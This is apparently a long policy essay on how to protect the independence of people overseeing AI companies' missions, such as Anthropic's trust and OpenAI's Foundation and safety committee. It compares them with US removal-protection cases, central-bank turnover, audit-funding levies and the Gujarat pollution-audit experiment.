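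*Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) supported the independence of American regulatory commissions for decades. But it was hard to reconcile with *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Court had struck down a law requiring the Senate's consent before a President could dismiss a postmaster. The Court distinguished the two cases by reasoning that commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission did not exercise executive power, because their work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial".

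*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) traces how later justices came to doubt that description. In 1988 the Court said that people would now consider the FTC executive "at least to some degree". It narrowed the exception further in a series of cases from 2010 to 2024, including a 2020 decision that ended the for-cause protection of the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

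In Slaughter's own case, Trump had written in the dismissal letters that the commissioners' continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, which is not one of the listed causes. A district court ordered her reinstatement, and an appeals court refused to suspend the order because *Humphrey's Executor* was still the law. The Supreme Court suspended it anyway, so she was out of office while the justices considered the case. On 29 June 2026 they ruled against her 6 to 3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises it. The FTC issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies in court, and the majority counted all of these as executive.

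Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal in this way and that the decision unsettled more than a century of practice, dating to the first federal railroad commission in 1887. The President can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions at will.

The ruling does not apply to AI companies' enforcers. A private trust or nonprofit exercises no executive power of the United States, so its founders can still write a for-cause rule into its governing documents. But the commissioners lost their protection without anyone proving wrongdoing and without Congress changing the statute. An enforcer needs to know the terms of the rule that protects it and who can change or reinterpret them.

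### The dispute over Lisa Cook

On the same day, the Supreme Court reached a different result for the Federal Reserve. Governor Lisa Cook's term runs until 2038, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). In August 2025 Trump announced that he was removing her for cause, citing allegations, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. Cook sued, and in September a district court kept her in office while the case continued.

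The Supreme Court left that order in place by 5 votes to 4. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) sets out the majority's main conclusions:

- Courts can review whether the President had cause, even though only the President can decide to remove a governor.
- A governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, perhaps only in writing, before removal.
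- A court can keep a governor in office during the lawsuit if she meets the usual conditions for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that preserves the position until trial.
- The Federal Reserve's for-cause protection is constitutional because the bank follows the tradition of the early national banks.

The justices did not define "cause". The government wanted it to cover any concern a President might have about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, which the majority thought too lenient. Cook wanted the traditional list of inefficiency, neglect and malfeasance, plus ineligibility, which the majority thought too strict. The majority required a "substantial threshold" that depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job.

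The third conclusion helped Cook most. The government had argued that even if she was right, any remedy, probably back pay, should wait until the end of the case. The majority answered that making her wait would seriously interfere with the Federal Reserve's independence. In 2025 the Court had weighed the same question differently for Gwynne Wilcox, a member of the National Labor Relations Board. It reasoned that letting a removed officer keep using executive power risked more harm than keeping a wrongly dismissed one out of office. Both had statutory protection against dismissal, but only Cook could keep working.

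The ruling didn't end the attempt to dismiss Cook. The justices noted that Trump could try again after giving her notice and a chance to respond. The White House then set up a three-person "committee of inquiry" made up of Trump's top economic adviser, his choice to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and his pick for Labor Secretary (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). In early November the two sides jointly asked the judge to pause the lawsuit (Raw Story, *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks*, 2026). Cook has refused to attend the 14 December hearing (Talking Points Memo, *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*, 2026), and her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made.

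A hearing is a weak safeguard if the accuser chooses the panel, but it still creates a record of the charges and evidence that a court can examine afterwards. An AI company's enforcer would need a court willing to review the reason for removal and an order keeping the enforcer in office during that review. These two protections have kept Cook in office for more than fifteen months since Trump announced her removal.

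### The inspectors general

Inspectors general look for waste, fraud and misconduct inside American government departments. Congress created the system in 1978, after the Watergate scandal. The President nominates the inspectors general of the larger departments, the Senate confirms them, and the President can remove them. Inspectors general closely resemble an AI company's internal overseers because they work inside the organisations they investigate.

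Congress never gave inspectors general for-cause protection. A 2008 law required the President to send Congress written reasons 30 days before removing one. In 2020 Trump dismissed the inspectors general of the intelligence community and the State Department, telling Congress little more than that he had lost confidence in them. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring the President to give a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", still 30 days in advance (The Washington Times, 2025).

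On 24 January 2025, the fifth day of his second term, Trump dismissed at least 17 inspectors general. They included the inspectors general of all but two cabinet departments. TribLive reported that each received the same two-sentence email attributing the decision to "changing priorities". Congress received neither the 30 days' notice nor the reasons required by law. Government lawyers later argued that the President could remove inspectors general without cause and without waiting 30 days.

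Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued in February to get their jobs back. On 24 September 2025, eight months after the dismissals, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025). To win a preliminary injunction, they had to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not put right. She thought they could not, because Trump could send Congress proper notice the day they returned and dismiss them again a month later. In her words, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025), their "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm".

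Reyes left open the possibility of back pay and put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided Slaughter's. Greenblatt (2025), a former inspector general of the Interior Department, pointed out in *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs* that Reyes did not rule on whether the 2022 law was constitutional.

The judge's decision follows from the kind of protection Congress chose. A notice-and-reasons rule entitles an office-holder to a month's delay and an explanation, so a court can treat the loss from a violation as a month's work. Under a for-cause rule, the loss would have been the job itself. The 2022 law set stricter requirements for the President's written explanation than the law it replaced, but it did not change the consequences of failing to provide one.

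An AI company could copy the law and improve on it by adding a consequence for violations. For example, its charter could void any dismissal without proper notice, so that the enforcer stays in office and can keep voting until the notice period ends. The company would then have to persuade a court that the dismissal was valid, instead of the enforcer having to prove that it was invalid.

### Measuring protection by how long people last

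Legal protections can differ widely from what happens to the people they cover. In 1992 the economists Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti tried to measure both for central banks. They scored the legal independence of central banks in 72 countries, using rules on matters such as the governor's term and dismissal. Then they calculated how often each bank's governor changed. A turnover rate of 0.25 changes per year means a new governor every four years on average. They reasoned that above roughly that rate, governors tend to hold office for less time than the governments they deal with, and probably have less independence.

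In industrial countries, stronger legal protection for central banks went with lower inflation. In developing countries it did not, but higher turnover of central bank governors went with higher inflation. Argentina had almost one new governor a year. The study concluded that where governments often ignored the law, turnover was the better guide to a central bank's actual independence.

Later research has made the measure look less reliable. In 2000, Jakob de Haan and Willem Kooi extended the data on developing countries and found that turnover of central bank governors was related to inflation only if they included countries with very high inflation. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and de Haan then collected data on governors' terms in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004. They found that high inflation itself made a governor more likely to be replaced, so the earlier correlation probably arose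 partly because inflation led to dismissals. Guillermo Vuletin and Ling Zhu found that early removals went with higher inflation mainly when the government replaced the governor with an ally.

Low turnover can mislead too, as Cukierman and his co-authors recognised, because a governor who always obliges the government may stay for decades.

Anthropic's trust shows how the turnover rate can be misread. From September 2023 to early December 2026, its trustees served a combined total of about eleven years and five left, a rate of about 0.44 departures per trustee per year. That is well above the 1992 threshold, but nothing public suggests that the company forced any of them out.

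The timing of departures would be more informative. In 1995 Cukierman and Webb counted how often a central bank governor left within six months of a change of government. For an AI company, one could count how often an enforcer leaves within six months of a serious disagreement with management, and whether the replacement has closer ties to the company. OpenAI's old board would score badly, because it lost most of the directors who had dismissed Sam Altman. The trust cannot be scored, because it has had no public disagreement with Anthropic.

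### Who can remove the AI companies' enforcers

| Enforcer | Who can end their service | Protection against dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| LTBT trustee | The other trustees, by not renewing a one-year term | No published for-cause rule |
| OpenAI Foundation director | The other directors | No for-cause rule that OpenAI has announced |
| SSC chair | The Foundation's board | No separate protection that OpenAI has announced |
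| State attorney general | Voters, or the legislature by impeachment | Neither company has any power to dismiss |

Besides not being renewed, a trustee may also be removable through the courts. In 2024, AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI companies' safety practices, pointed out a clause that lets Anthropic, and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, enforce the trust agreement. Courts can ordinarily remove trustees who seriously breach their duties, so a hostile group of stockholders might ask a court to do so. The trustees would still have some protection, because a judge would have to approve the removal.

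OpenAI's Foundation has no stockholders who could vote its directors out, but in November 2023 four of the six directors voted Altman off the board and dismissed him as chief executive. An attorney general can ask a court to remove a charity's directors for serious misconduct, but it would be hard to prove that leniency toward the company was misconduct. Delaware law gives directors one advantage over the inspectors general. If a director disputes a removal, the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, can quickly decide who holds the seat, though this helps the director only if the removal broke a rule.

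Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, is the most exposed to removal. Boards normally choose the members of their own committees, and because OpenAI's two boards overlap, many of the people whose releases he can halt could also replace him. The committee is better protected than its chair because its powers come from the California memorandum, which OpenAI cannot end alone.

Anthropic's directors, whom the trust chooses, may gain some protection if the board becomes staggered. Under Delaware law, stockholders can remove the directors of a staggered board only for cause, unless the charter allows removal without cause.

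Designers should also consider what happens while a dismissed enforcer's seat is empty. OpenAI's committee has to act to stop a release, so if it had no members, releases would go ahead. But the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, so an empty Foundation board would block the change. Removing enforcers is most tempting when their absence lets the company proceed. A quorum rule, which sets how many members must be present for a body to act, would help only if the company needs the body's approval.

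### Ending the trust as a way of removing its trustees

A company that can't dismiss its enforcers may still be able to abolish their office or take away their powers. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, could keep their positions but lose their powers.

On the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the lawyers who designed the trust described three ways to amend it. The trustees and stockholders can agree to a change. The trustees and the company's directors could also agree to one until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Under the failsafe, a supermajority of stockholders can amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The lawyers explained that the required majority grows over time because Anthropic will have gained experience with the trust and because more powerful technology calls for a firmer commitment.

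AI Lab Watch argued that outsiders could not judge the trust without knowing the size of that majority. A few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to reach it easily. Even if they never used it, trustees who knew that stockholders could abolish their powers might avoid offending them. AI Lab Watch accepted that somebody might need to intervene if the trust collapsed or acted illegitimately, and it did not want the trust to be as strong as possible. Its complaint was about secrecy, and it is a fair one because a 60% threshold would create a very different trust from a 95% threshold.

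Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, has since reported that the threshold was 75% of voting power until November 2025, based on an automated reading of its source. Meeting that threshold, which did not count every class of share, was one of two routes. The other required majorities of founders' and preferred stock. The later threshold is presumably higher, if the required majority grew as the lawyers described.

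In October 2026, before the stock market listing, loops found no clause in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that let stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. The failsafe that allowed stockholders to override the trust therefore had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. The certificate also referred to a private voting agreement that might limit how the trust chooses directors. Stockholders could not use the certificate to take the trust's stock, but they might have been able to change the trustees' instructions for voting it.

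The listing changed who matters most in such a vote. If a decision on the trust counted all the general votes, outside investors could not reach even a bare majority without the founders, who hold 50.1%. To reach a higher threshold *q*, the founders would need (*q* − 0.501)/0.499 of everyone else's votes, which is about half for a 75% threshold and about 70% for an 85% threshold. These figures are only an illustration, because a vote on the trust may follow different rules.

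If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, Anthropic has reduced the danger that AI Lab Watch described, in which Amazon or Google ends the trust to protect its investment. The listing also made the danger from management more important. The founders include the chief executive and the president, whom the trust's directors are supposed to oversee. A trustee who once had to worry about offending large investors may now worry more about offending Dario Amodei and his colleagues. KSL reported that Anthropic wrote in the filing that its arrangements for the future were meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". That flexibility is valuable if the trust fails, but it reassures trustees less when the founders are the ones who want the change.

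### Resignation under pressure

Enforcers can also leave without anyone removing them. Most of OpenAI's old directors agreed to leave in November 2023, so a rule allowing removal only for cause would have given them nothing to challenge in court.

Central banks have had similar departures. Thomas McCabe resigned as chair of the Federal Reserve in 1951 after a dispute with President Harry Truman's administration over interest rates. Truman replaced him with William McChesney Martin, a Treasury official who had helped negotiate its settlement. Martin then defended the Federal Reserve's independence for almost two decades, so even a replacement from the administration's side doesn't always favor the administration.

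Removal rules can still help a little by allowing an enforcer to refuse demands. Cook has been able to reject the White House's demands because she has a court order and a salary. The OpenAI directors had legal authority, but nearly all the company's employees might have left, which would have destroyed much of what the directors were trying to govern. A removal rule can't protect an enforcer from that kind of pressure.

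### The cost of a strict rule

Rules that allow removal only for cause protect bad enforcers as well as good ones. A trustee who attends every meeting without reading the papers may be neglecting the job, but colleagues would struggle to prove it. One who reads the papers but misjudges the risk of a new model has probably given no cause for removal. If a court took a year to decide whether either trustee could be removed, the company might release several models while an unsuitable person helped oversee it.

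A broad definition of cause would make bad enforcers easier to dismiss, but it would also give a company an excuse to dismiss good ones. The government's argument in Cook's case shows the extent of this risk, because anyone who wants to remove a person can nearly always claim some concern about their competence. A narrower definition could list repeated absence, undisclosed conflicts of interest and refusal to do the work, and state that disagreement with management is never a cause.

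Who decides on removal matters as much as the list of grounds for it. Suppose a company has won over three of five trustees. If three votes are enough to remove a trustee, those three can dismiss the other two. If removal requires all four of the accused trustee's colleagues to agree, each independent trustee can protect the other. But the same rule would let one friend protect a lazy or dishonest trustee. An outside judge or arbitrator could break that deadlock, as long as the company did not choose them.

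A fixed term limits how long for-cause protection can keep the wrong person in the job, so the protection is much easier to accept for three or four years than for fourteen. For-cause protection alone would do little for Anthropic's trustees, because their colleagues can wait for a one-year term to end.

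## Independent funding and conflicts of interest

A company can also pressure its enforcers by threatening to stop paying for their work. The threat can work even if the company never carries it out, because enforcers whose next budget depends on the company have a reason not to upset it. Even enforcers with a secure budget may have personal financial ties to the company.

### Four ways to pay an enforcer

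Funding arrangements differ mainly in how much control the company keeps once it has started paying. The table lists them from the most company control to the least.

| Arrangement | What the company can still do | How long the money lasts without its goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly grant | Reduce or end it at the next budget | Up to a year |
| Multi-year contract | Refuse to renew, or break it and pay damages | Until the contract ends |
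| Irrevocable endowment | Nothing, if the first payment was large enough | Indefinitely |
| Compulsory levy set by a third party | Lobby the third party | As long as the third party keeps collecting |

A multi-year contract works much like a renewable term of office, because the pressure grows as the next negotiation approaches.

An endowment avoids this by paying for the work out of investment returns. Endowments commonly spend about 4% of their value each year, so that returns can replace the money and keep up with inflation. An enforcer with a yearly budget of $10 million would therefore need an endowment of $250 million ($10 million ÷ 0.04). That is two and a half times the cost of a ten-year contract, but it is less than a day and a half of Anthropic's recent revenue, so a leading AI company can't plausibly cite cost as its reason for not endowing its enforcer.

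The last two places in the ranking are debatable. A company decides how large an endowment to set up and can choose badly, whereas it has no say in a levy. But a levy leaves the enforcer dependent on whoever sets it.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created an Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post. The board's rulings on individual posts bind the company. In December 2019 Meta committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust that pays the board's costs. It expected the money to last at least six years, at about $22 million a year. Meta added $150 million in July 2022. The board laid off some of its staff in 2024, and by 2025 Meta had pledged at least $35 million a year through 2027.

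Meta can't take back what it has put into the trust, so it can't respond to a ruling by immediately cutting off that money. But the trust was never large enough to be an endowment. At a 4% annual draw, $130 million yields $5.2 million a year, and the two payments together yield $11.2 million. To spend $35 million a year indefinitely, the board would need $875 million. Instead, it spends its capital and needs Meta to pay again every few years, so the arrangement is in practice a series of multi-year contracts paid in advance.

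No public evidence shows that Meta used the money to punish the board, and the board has kept criticising the company. In April 2025 it rebuked Meta for rushing out a major change to its content rules that January. But most of the board's rulings cost Meta little, so they are weak evidence of what an enforcer funded the same way would do about a product worth billions.

### The levy that pays for audit regulation

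American accountants once funded their own overseer, the Public Oversight Board. In 2000 the accountants' professional institute refused to pay for special reviews that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, had asked the board to carry out. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies, and funded it through a compulsory levy.

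Listed companies pay most of the levy and brokers and dealers pay the rest, so the audit firms that the PCAOB inspects do not control most of its budget. The PCAOB divides the listed companies' part among those that owe it, in proportion to their stock market value. An audit firm may not give a clean opinion on the accounts of a company that is behind on its share, so no single listed company can withhold its money in protest.

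The levy, however, protects the PCAOB from the accountants by making it dependent on the government, because the SEC must approve the budget and the levy every year. The PCAOB's budget fell 9.4%, from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026, after new leadership took over at the SEC. Supporters can call this a correction of overspending and critics can call it political pressure, and the approval procedure would look the same in either case.

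No AI company's mission enforcer has such a levy. A company couldn't create one by itself, since a payment it can repeal isn't compulsory. A levy on AI companies would also have few payers, so each would have a lot to gain from lobbying to reduce it. OpenAI's restructuring agreements apply the idea in a limited way. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the attorneys general can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to evaluate the transactions that require advance notice. The company must also provide staff and resources to the Foundation free of charge, but it has not published the agreement that covers this.

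### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when organizations stop choosing and paying their own monitors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants with high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Because the plant picked and paid the auditor, an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

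In 2009 the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan began a two-year experiment with the regulator, which they published in 2013. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under a new system. The other plants went on hiring auditors as before. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
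- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if these checks showed that their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

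The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on an index of several pollutants. This average change was modest, and the reductions were concentrated among the plants that had polluted most. This is the most important result for oversight in general, because honest reports are of little use unless they change what the watched party does.

Random assignment makes it very likely that the new system caused both improvements, but it can't show which part of the system caused them. Auditors may have become honest because the plant no longer paid them, because someone might repeat their measurements, or because accuracy earned them more money. To isolate the effect of who paid the auditors, the researchers would have needed another group of plants whose auditors were paid from the central pool but faced no checks and received no bonuses. The bonuses started later than the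 other changes, but their effect still can't be isolated, because by then the auditors had also been subject to checks for a year.

Some auditors worked under both systems in the same period and reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

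The experiment is a good argument against letting AI companies choose and pay the firms that test their models, but it is weaker support for endowing a trust or a committee. An endowment copies only the change in payment, which the experiment did not test on its own. Also, no instrument can check whether a committee was right to allow a release, whereas a second team can check a chimney reading by measuring again.

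### An endowment in the watched company's shares

The OpenAI Foundation has far more money than any enforcer needs, and nearly all of it depends on the company it oversees. Not For Private Gain (2026) put its stake at close to $200 billion in September. The estimate starts from the 26% the Foundation held in October 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If all of it bought new shares, the Foundation's stake shrank to 26% × 730/852, or 22.3%, which was worth about $190 billion.

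If the Safety and Security Committee halted an important release and OpenAI's value fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $20 billion. In March the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, so the loss would equal about twenty years of grants at that rate. An endowment of the same size in a broad mix of investments would lose very little.

The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. The 2025 statement Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant would reward speed where the public needed caution, and might bias the committee's decisions on releases. The incentive would be strongest if the price neared the target shortly before the deadline, when a delay of a few months could cost the Foundation the entire award.

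The reply is that this wealth also funds the mission. The Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, and its directors cannot keep the proceeds of a higher share price. A director who hesitates to lose the Foundation $20 billion may be thinking of the patients that money could help. The Foundation could also still pay for oversight after such a loss, since spending 4% of the remaining $180 billion each year would provide $7.2 billion. The committee has also used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it had formally asked for two delays and met no resistance. OpenAI has not said how long those delays lasted or how much they cost.

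The shareholding still creates a conflict of interest, even though the reply shows that it is not a bribe, because a charitable reason to protect the share price favors the same decisions as an investor's. The restructuring agreements forbid the company's directors to consider the financial interests of stockholders, including the Foundation, on safety and security issues. But a director could still consider those interests by describing a lower share price as a loss of future grants.

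The Foundation could reduce the conflict by selling its ordinary shares, and it would still appoint the company's directors through its Class N stock. But it would lose some protection against other shareholders, who can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. While the Foundation holds 22.3% of the shares, removing a director without its support takes about 86% of the remaining votes. If it sold everything, 67% would be enough. A sale that large would also be difficult before OpenAI lists its shares, which it reportedly plans to do by 2027. After a listing, the most sensible course would be to sell part of the stake gradually, on a schedule fixed in advance so that directors can't time sales around a release.

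### What Anthropic's trustees may own and earn

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic announced in July 2026 that they are paid only for their time and service. If a trustee's decision lowers Anthropic's value by 10%, the trustee loses nothing directly. The lack of a stake is probably the trust's best safeguard, because it removes a strong temptation without making a bad trustee harder to replace.

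Pay can still influence a trustee. Anthropic did not disclose the amount in its July announcement. A modest fee would matter little to someone with another career, but a large one would make the seat worth keeping. Trustees who set their own pay may also set it too high, as those of Hawaii's Bishop Estate did. The safest arrangement is a published amount that rises with inflation and that neither the company nor the trustees can change alone.

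A ban on owning shares also doesn't cover ties between the company and a trustee's employer. Christopher Stubbs, who became a trustee in October 2026, had been senior adviser on AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences until earlier that month. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026), he had helped its members get access to leading AI models, including Anthropic's Claude. He remains a professor there and sits on the faculty's committee on generative AI. The connection is slight because Harvard is one of many customers, but he would do well to stay out of the committee's decisions about which company's models to buy.

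Donations could create a larger conflict. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which Kahn described as separate from the trust. Reports at the time expected the company to be valued at more than $2 trillion, which would make those shares worth over $100 billion. The fund plans to give to philanthropic organisations, and two of the trust's four trustees, Neil Buddy Shah and Richard Fontaine, run nonprofits. Nothing suggests that either organisation has received or asked for money from the fund. A rule against grants to a trustee's organisation, both during the trustee's service and for some years afterwards, would be easier to adopt now than after the first application arrives.

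The ban on financial stakes applies to the trustees but not to the directors they elect. Anthropic observed in 2023 that companies often pay directors in shares, which aligns the directors with stockholders. A trustee with no financial stake could therefore elect a director who becomes a substantial stockholder on joining the board.

### Jobs after leaving

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from the trust to an executive post at Anthropic in August 2026 raises the question of whether former enforcers should have to wait through a cooling-off period before working for the company. American law makes senior bank examiners wait one year before taking a job with a bank they recently examined. The same rule, applied to the trust, would have stopped Cuéllar from joining Anthropic when he did.

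Research on whether regulators go easy on firms to win jobs is mixed. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and three other accounting scholars followed 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on cases of misleading accounts. Those who later left for private law firms had been tougher on average than the others, perhaps because a strong record in court helps lawyers get hired. There was some evidence of leniency among lawyers who joined firms that defend clients against the SEC.

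AI enforcers are less likely than prosecutors to benefit from a reputation for toughness. Many law firms compete to hire a formidable prosecutor, whereas a trustee who wants to work on advanced AI has only a few possible employers and oversees one of them. A cooling-off period would prevent the company from making some good hires and might deter mid-career candidates. One or two years seems reasonable despite these drawbacks, and the company could compensate former trustees for the wait at a rate set when they were appointed.

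### OpenAI's directors and their companies

OpenAI has no comparable bar on outside interests. In September 2026, before Paul Christiano joined the board, Not For Private Gain found that six of the Foundation's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

| Director | Outside interest |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences |
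| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Leads Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Leads BNY, a customer |

These ties vary in strength. BNY is a large bank that could buy its AI elsewhere, and a delayed model would hardly affect its results. Taylor's company, Sierra, runs its products on OpenAI's models, so it has more to gain from new releases and good terms. A customer can also want caution, since its own clients will complain if a model misbehaves.

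The usual remedy is recusal, in which a director with a conflict leaves the room and doesn't vote. This works when conflicts are occasional, but a tie to OpenAI's products could matter at nearly every important release. If all six directors with such ties had recused themselves each time, only four of the ten would have remained. The only remedy for a permanent conflict is to choose a different director.

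OpenAI's restructuring agreements require a majority of independent directors on the company's board. Independent directors can't be employees or managers, or have a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides who meets that standard. On a narrow reading, every director except Altman qualifies, because he is the only one in management. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant". A better rule would leave the decision to someone outside the board, or at least require the board to publish its reasons for each director.

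### Two boards with nearly the same members

The overlap between OpenAI's boards is a more basic problem. When the restructuring took effect, Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the two boards as virtually identical, with Kolter the only exception. That was still true in early September 2026, when nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board.

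Directors who serve on both boards act for the Foundation when it approves decisions they have already made for the company. They also choose the company's directors, which mostly means choosing themselves. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors would barely check the business. It would mainly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft, so the special stock that carries this power would protect management instead of the mission.

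The restructuring agreements require directors on both boards to attend yearly training on their separate duties. The company's own chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers. It may help directors who are confused about which role they are in, but it can't provide a second opinion when the same people fill both roles.

The one real advantage of overlap is that it gives Foundation directors better information. Directors of the company hear about problems directly, while a Foundation director from outside may receive a summary weeks later. The agreements let Kolter observe the company's board meetings without being a member, which gives him much of the information without the second set of duties. It is therefore hard to see why most Foundation directors need full seats on both boards.

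The corporate law scholar Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that Altman had selected the current board and that it probably wouldn't do "anything crazy" soon. But he argued that a structure has to work for decades, under successors who may be "not as congenial". The overlap makes the Foundation acceptable to management for now, but it doesn't guarantee that later directors will be friendly to the company or good at overseeing it.

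### Whether Christiano's appointment met the requirement

The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI one year, until late October 2026, to have at least one director besides the committee's chair who serves only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment in September appeared to meet that requirement, because he is only an observer on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation linked the appointment to the commitments made to the attorneys general but did not say that he filled this seat.

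He makes little difference to votes of the full board. If no other seats changed, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards and can outvote the other two. He matters more on the Safety and Security Committee, which he joined at the same time. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode from November 2025, listed the committee's four members as Kolter, D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, and described them as part-time volunteers. If they all remain, two of the five members now sit only on the Foundation's board, and they need one more vote for a majority.

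A director who serves on only one board can still have other conflicts of interest. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and the Foundation did not say in its announcement whether he still holds shares in the company. He is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. The Foundation stated that he would recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This protects the government's evaluations from his role at OpenAI, but it also deprives them of one of the field's best-known safety researchers.

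### The cost of guaranteed money

Secure funding removes one of the few sanctions for poor work. If a committee on a yearly grant stops reading its papers, the funder can refuse to renew the grant. With a $250 million endowment, the same committee can approve every release after a short phone call and still have $10 million to spend the next year. Its members may even become more cautious about offending anyone, since they can now avoid conflict and still have a permanent income.

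The Gujarat experiment suggests that an enforcer can be penalized for poor work without giving the company it watches control over the penalty. The auditors' fees didn't depend on pleasing the plants, but in the second year they depended on accuracy, as measured by other people. An AI company could endow its enforcer and let a court or an attorney general move the money to a different body with the same purpose if the first one stopped doing its job. Courts already redirect charitable gifts whose original purpose has failed. The company should never get the money back, or it would profit from proving that its enforcer had failed.

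Deciding what counts as failure is difficult because bad judgment about a model's risks is harder to verify than missed meetings or unspent budgets. If the outside reviewer can cut funding over a disagreement about judgment, the enforcer comes under the reviewer's control, much as the PCAOB is under the SEC's. A sensible compromise would guarantee enough funding for the enforcer's basic work and let the reviewer stop that funding only for failures that a court could establish from records.

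## Staff and advisers of the enforcer's own

Even when their terms and funding are secure, most people who enforce an AI company's mission do it part-time, alongside other careers. They meet occasionally and read what the company sends them.

Members of a committee can use a power over a decision only if they know the decision is coming, understand it well enough to judge, and have an alternative ready in time. Suppose a company wants to resume testing a model after a security failure. If managers treat this as routine engineering, the committee never hears about it. If it does hear, it may get a ten-page summary written by people who want to resume. If members doubt the summary, someone has to work out whether a safer test is possible and how long it would take. Otherwise they can only accept or block the company's plan, and blocking it is hard to defend without an alternative.

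When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, everyone it needed to carry out the decision worked for the company. The board made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. Three days later, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), Murati and nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. A few employees of the board's own could have helped it prepare a successor and an explanation before it acted, though they could not have stopped the revolt.

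### What own staff consists of

An enforcer has its own staff, in the full sense, if it has all of these:

- **Control over jobs.** The enforcer hires its staff, sets their pay and can dismiss them. The company has no veto and cannot promote or punish them.
- **Separate lawyers.** When the enforcer and the company disagree about the enforcer's powers, the company's lawyers have a client on the other side.
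- **Technical experts.** They can read test results critically and run tests themselves.
- **Direct access.** Staff can open records and speak to employees without asking management each time.
- **A protected budget.** The company cannot cut it in response to an unwelcome decision.

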